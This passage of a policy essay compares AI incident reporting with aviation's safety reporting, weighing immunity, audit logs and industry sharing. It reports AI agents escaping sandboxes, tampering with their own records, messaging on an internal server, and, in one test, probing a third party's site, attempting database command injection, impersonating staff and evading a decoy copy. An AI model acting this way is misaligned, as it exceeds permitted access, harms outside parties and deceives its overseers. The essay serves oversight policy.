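American pilots trusted NASA rather than the FAA with their mistakes, because NASA could not punish them. New York's arrangement is closer to the FAA's, since its new office will both monitor incidents and enforce the law. The EU's AI Office also does both, and developers have probably noticed that OpenAI's notification led to an investigation. The office had reason to ask for more information, but a company with a borderline event may now prefer to say nothing. California at least separates the two roles by having the attorney general enforce SB 53. NIST is the most like NASA because it has no power to impose fines, but under the federal guidance it shares the role with the NSA and CISA.

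NASA also removes the names of reporters and airlines before publishing a report. This hides their identities because thousands of flights resemble one another. But only a handful of companies train the most powerful AI models, and the details that make a report useful, such as how a test was set up, would often identify the company. Removing an employee's name could still hide their identity inside a large company, at least if many people had seen the event.

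Aviation's system also receives reports from many independent people. If a captain says nothing about an early descent, the first officer or a controller may report it. The AI laws place the main duty to report on the company that made the mistake. GovAI notes that the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, government testers, the companies that agents had broken into, and the developers themselves. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) looks at other sectors' systems and argues for combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting. Outside firms run some AI tests, including the one in which Google's incident happened, but California weakened this source of reports when it removed contractors from SB 53's whistleblower protections.

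Open-weight models create a larger gap because anyone can download and run them, and the developer cannot see what happens on other people's computers. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) therefore argues that reporting should cover everyone who supplies or uses a model, not only the company that trained it.

AI developers have a great advantage over aviation because they can automatically record almost everything an agent does. An auditor with complete logs could choose runs at random and count the escapes. If 3,000 runs contained none, the rule of three would put the rate below about 1 in 1,000. A company that makes a million runs could still have up to about 1,000 escapes, but the audit would provide an estimate of the rate, which voluntary reports cannot.

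Logs are useful only if they are accurate and someone can interpret them. Matias and Zhang warn that training can give models an incentive to mislead testers and investigators, and OpenAI's agents had already tampered with some of their records. Logs of an agent's actions also do not show why an on-call engineer let a test continue, so investigators still need people to tell them.

### Feedback between competitors

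NASA can alert every airline to a dangerous approach, but according to GovAI, the EU does not require AI developers to routinely share what they learn with the rest of the industry. Developers have a voluntary agreement to share information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Future of Life Institute (2025) says the agreement covers vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, but that details of how companies use it are unclear. Anthropic looked for escapes in its own records after OpenAI publicly announced the attack, which suggests that the agreement had not prompted an earlier search.

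Airlines compete, as AI companies do, but an account of a bad landing reveals little that a rival could use. An account of an AI agent's escape may reveal what a new model can do or how the company trains it. A neutral body could remove some of those details and share the cause of the escape.

The lessons also have to be shared quickly, because a developer may replace a model within months. A report about a dangerous mountain near Las Vegas will still be useful in ten years, but a report that records only how one model behaved will soon be out of date. Recording the mechanism behind the behavior keeps a report useful for longer, because the next model may well face a similar grader or reach the internet through a similar server.

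### For and against immunity

A candid report might explain what failed, what engineers knew and when they knew it. Hoefer points out that this information is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to another developer trying to prevent the same failure. Lawyers will therefore advise companies to write less. For this reason, IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes a safe harbor to protect companies from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting system. Near-misses have the strongest claim to this protection, because nobody may ever learn of them otherwise and there is no victim to compensate.

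One argument against immunity is that the FAA waives penalties only for inadvertent violations, such as a pilot misreading an altitude. A developer that switches off safeguards for a test, sees agents leave the sandbox and keeps the test running has made a series of decisions, and aviation's terms would not excuse a deliberate violation.

Immunity could also weaken one of the few incentives to prevent incidents. Fischer and Presta say that companies already bear no responsibility for most of what their agents do. The main federal hacking law requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorization, and it is hard to identify that person when an agent acts by itself. If developers face so little legal risk, the public would gain little by promising them more protection. Developers might answer that the law is changing and that the attorneys general of California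 and Alabama are already investigating OpenAI.

Immunity is also less useful to regulators when there are logs. The FAA offered it to pilots because much of the evidence was in their memories, whereas a government can order an AI developer to preserve its logs and hand them over. But officials would have to know that something had happened, and the company usually finds out first.

Finally, companies could abuse a broad safe harbor, as the head of the FAA accused one airline of doing in the 1970s. An AI company could file thousands of vague reports to protect itself against any future case.

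A narrower protection avoids most of these problems. Reynard, who ran aviation's reporting system, considered its ban on using reports as evidence more essential than its waiver of penalties. A similar ban for AI would stop regulators and plaintiffs from using a near-miss report in court, but the company would still be liable for any harm they could prove with other evidence. Employees who report could have stronger protection than the company, since they have more to lose and less control over how it runs its tests. The ban would be hard to draft because a report often leads investigators to other evidence, and judges would have to decide which evidence came from the report.

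IAPS suggests another incentive, in which developers pay a deposit and get it back in stages if they take part in good faith. A company would then lose money by staying silent, but whoever judged its good faith would not know what it had left out.

### What public records can show

The public can also consult the AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm from AI. Its founder has written that companies repeat one another's mistakes because there is no collective memory of them. A later note from the database describes its accomplishments as real but "far from enough" and says that AI differs from aviation in important respects. The database has focused on harm from systems already in use and has not tracked near-misses, so it would not normally contain an event like OpenAI's discovery in May.

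Accounts of actual harm are also hard to compare. Matias and Zhang point out that there are no standards for reporting or analyzing AI incidents, and warn that transparency efforts will be unreliable until there are.

### Two reports that nobody required

*Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026) describes an October 2026 incident in which Trajectory Labs, a small company that tests AI models, gave agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents searched the website of Epoch AI, a research group, for answers that did not exist. They looked for hidden parts of the site, tried to insert commands into its database and impersonated named members of Epoch's staff. When Trajectory redirected them to a copy of the site, they recognized the copy and twice found their way back to the real one.

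Nobody was harmed. Both organizations published accounts on the same day in November, although no regulator had required them to. Trajectory described its own failures in detail, including a gap in oversight when a manager went on medical leave. Epoch proposed that testers should get consent before a test that involves someone else's systems, monitor the test while it runs, and report fully afterwards.

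Neely thinks safety rules usually begin this way. Ship insurers paid for Lloyd's Register to inspect hulls, and fire insurers funded Underwriters Laboratories to test electrical equipment, both long before governments wrote the rules into law. On this view, regulators should wait to see which private practices work and then adopt them.

Neely admits that two reports are weak evidence for that view. Both organizations also had reasons to be open, since one sells tests of AI models and has to look trustworthy, and the other, Epoch, was the one harmed. Neely thinks each was honest mainly because it knew the other would publish.

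A developer faces no such pressure when a near-miss stays inside its own systems. When OpenAI's staff found agents leaving messages on an internal server in May, no outside organization such as Epoch was in a position to notice and write its own account.
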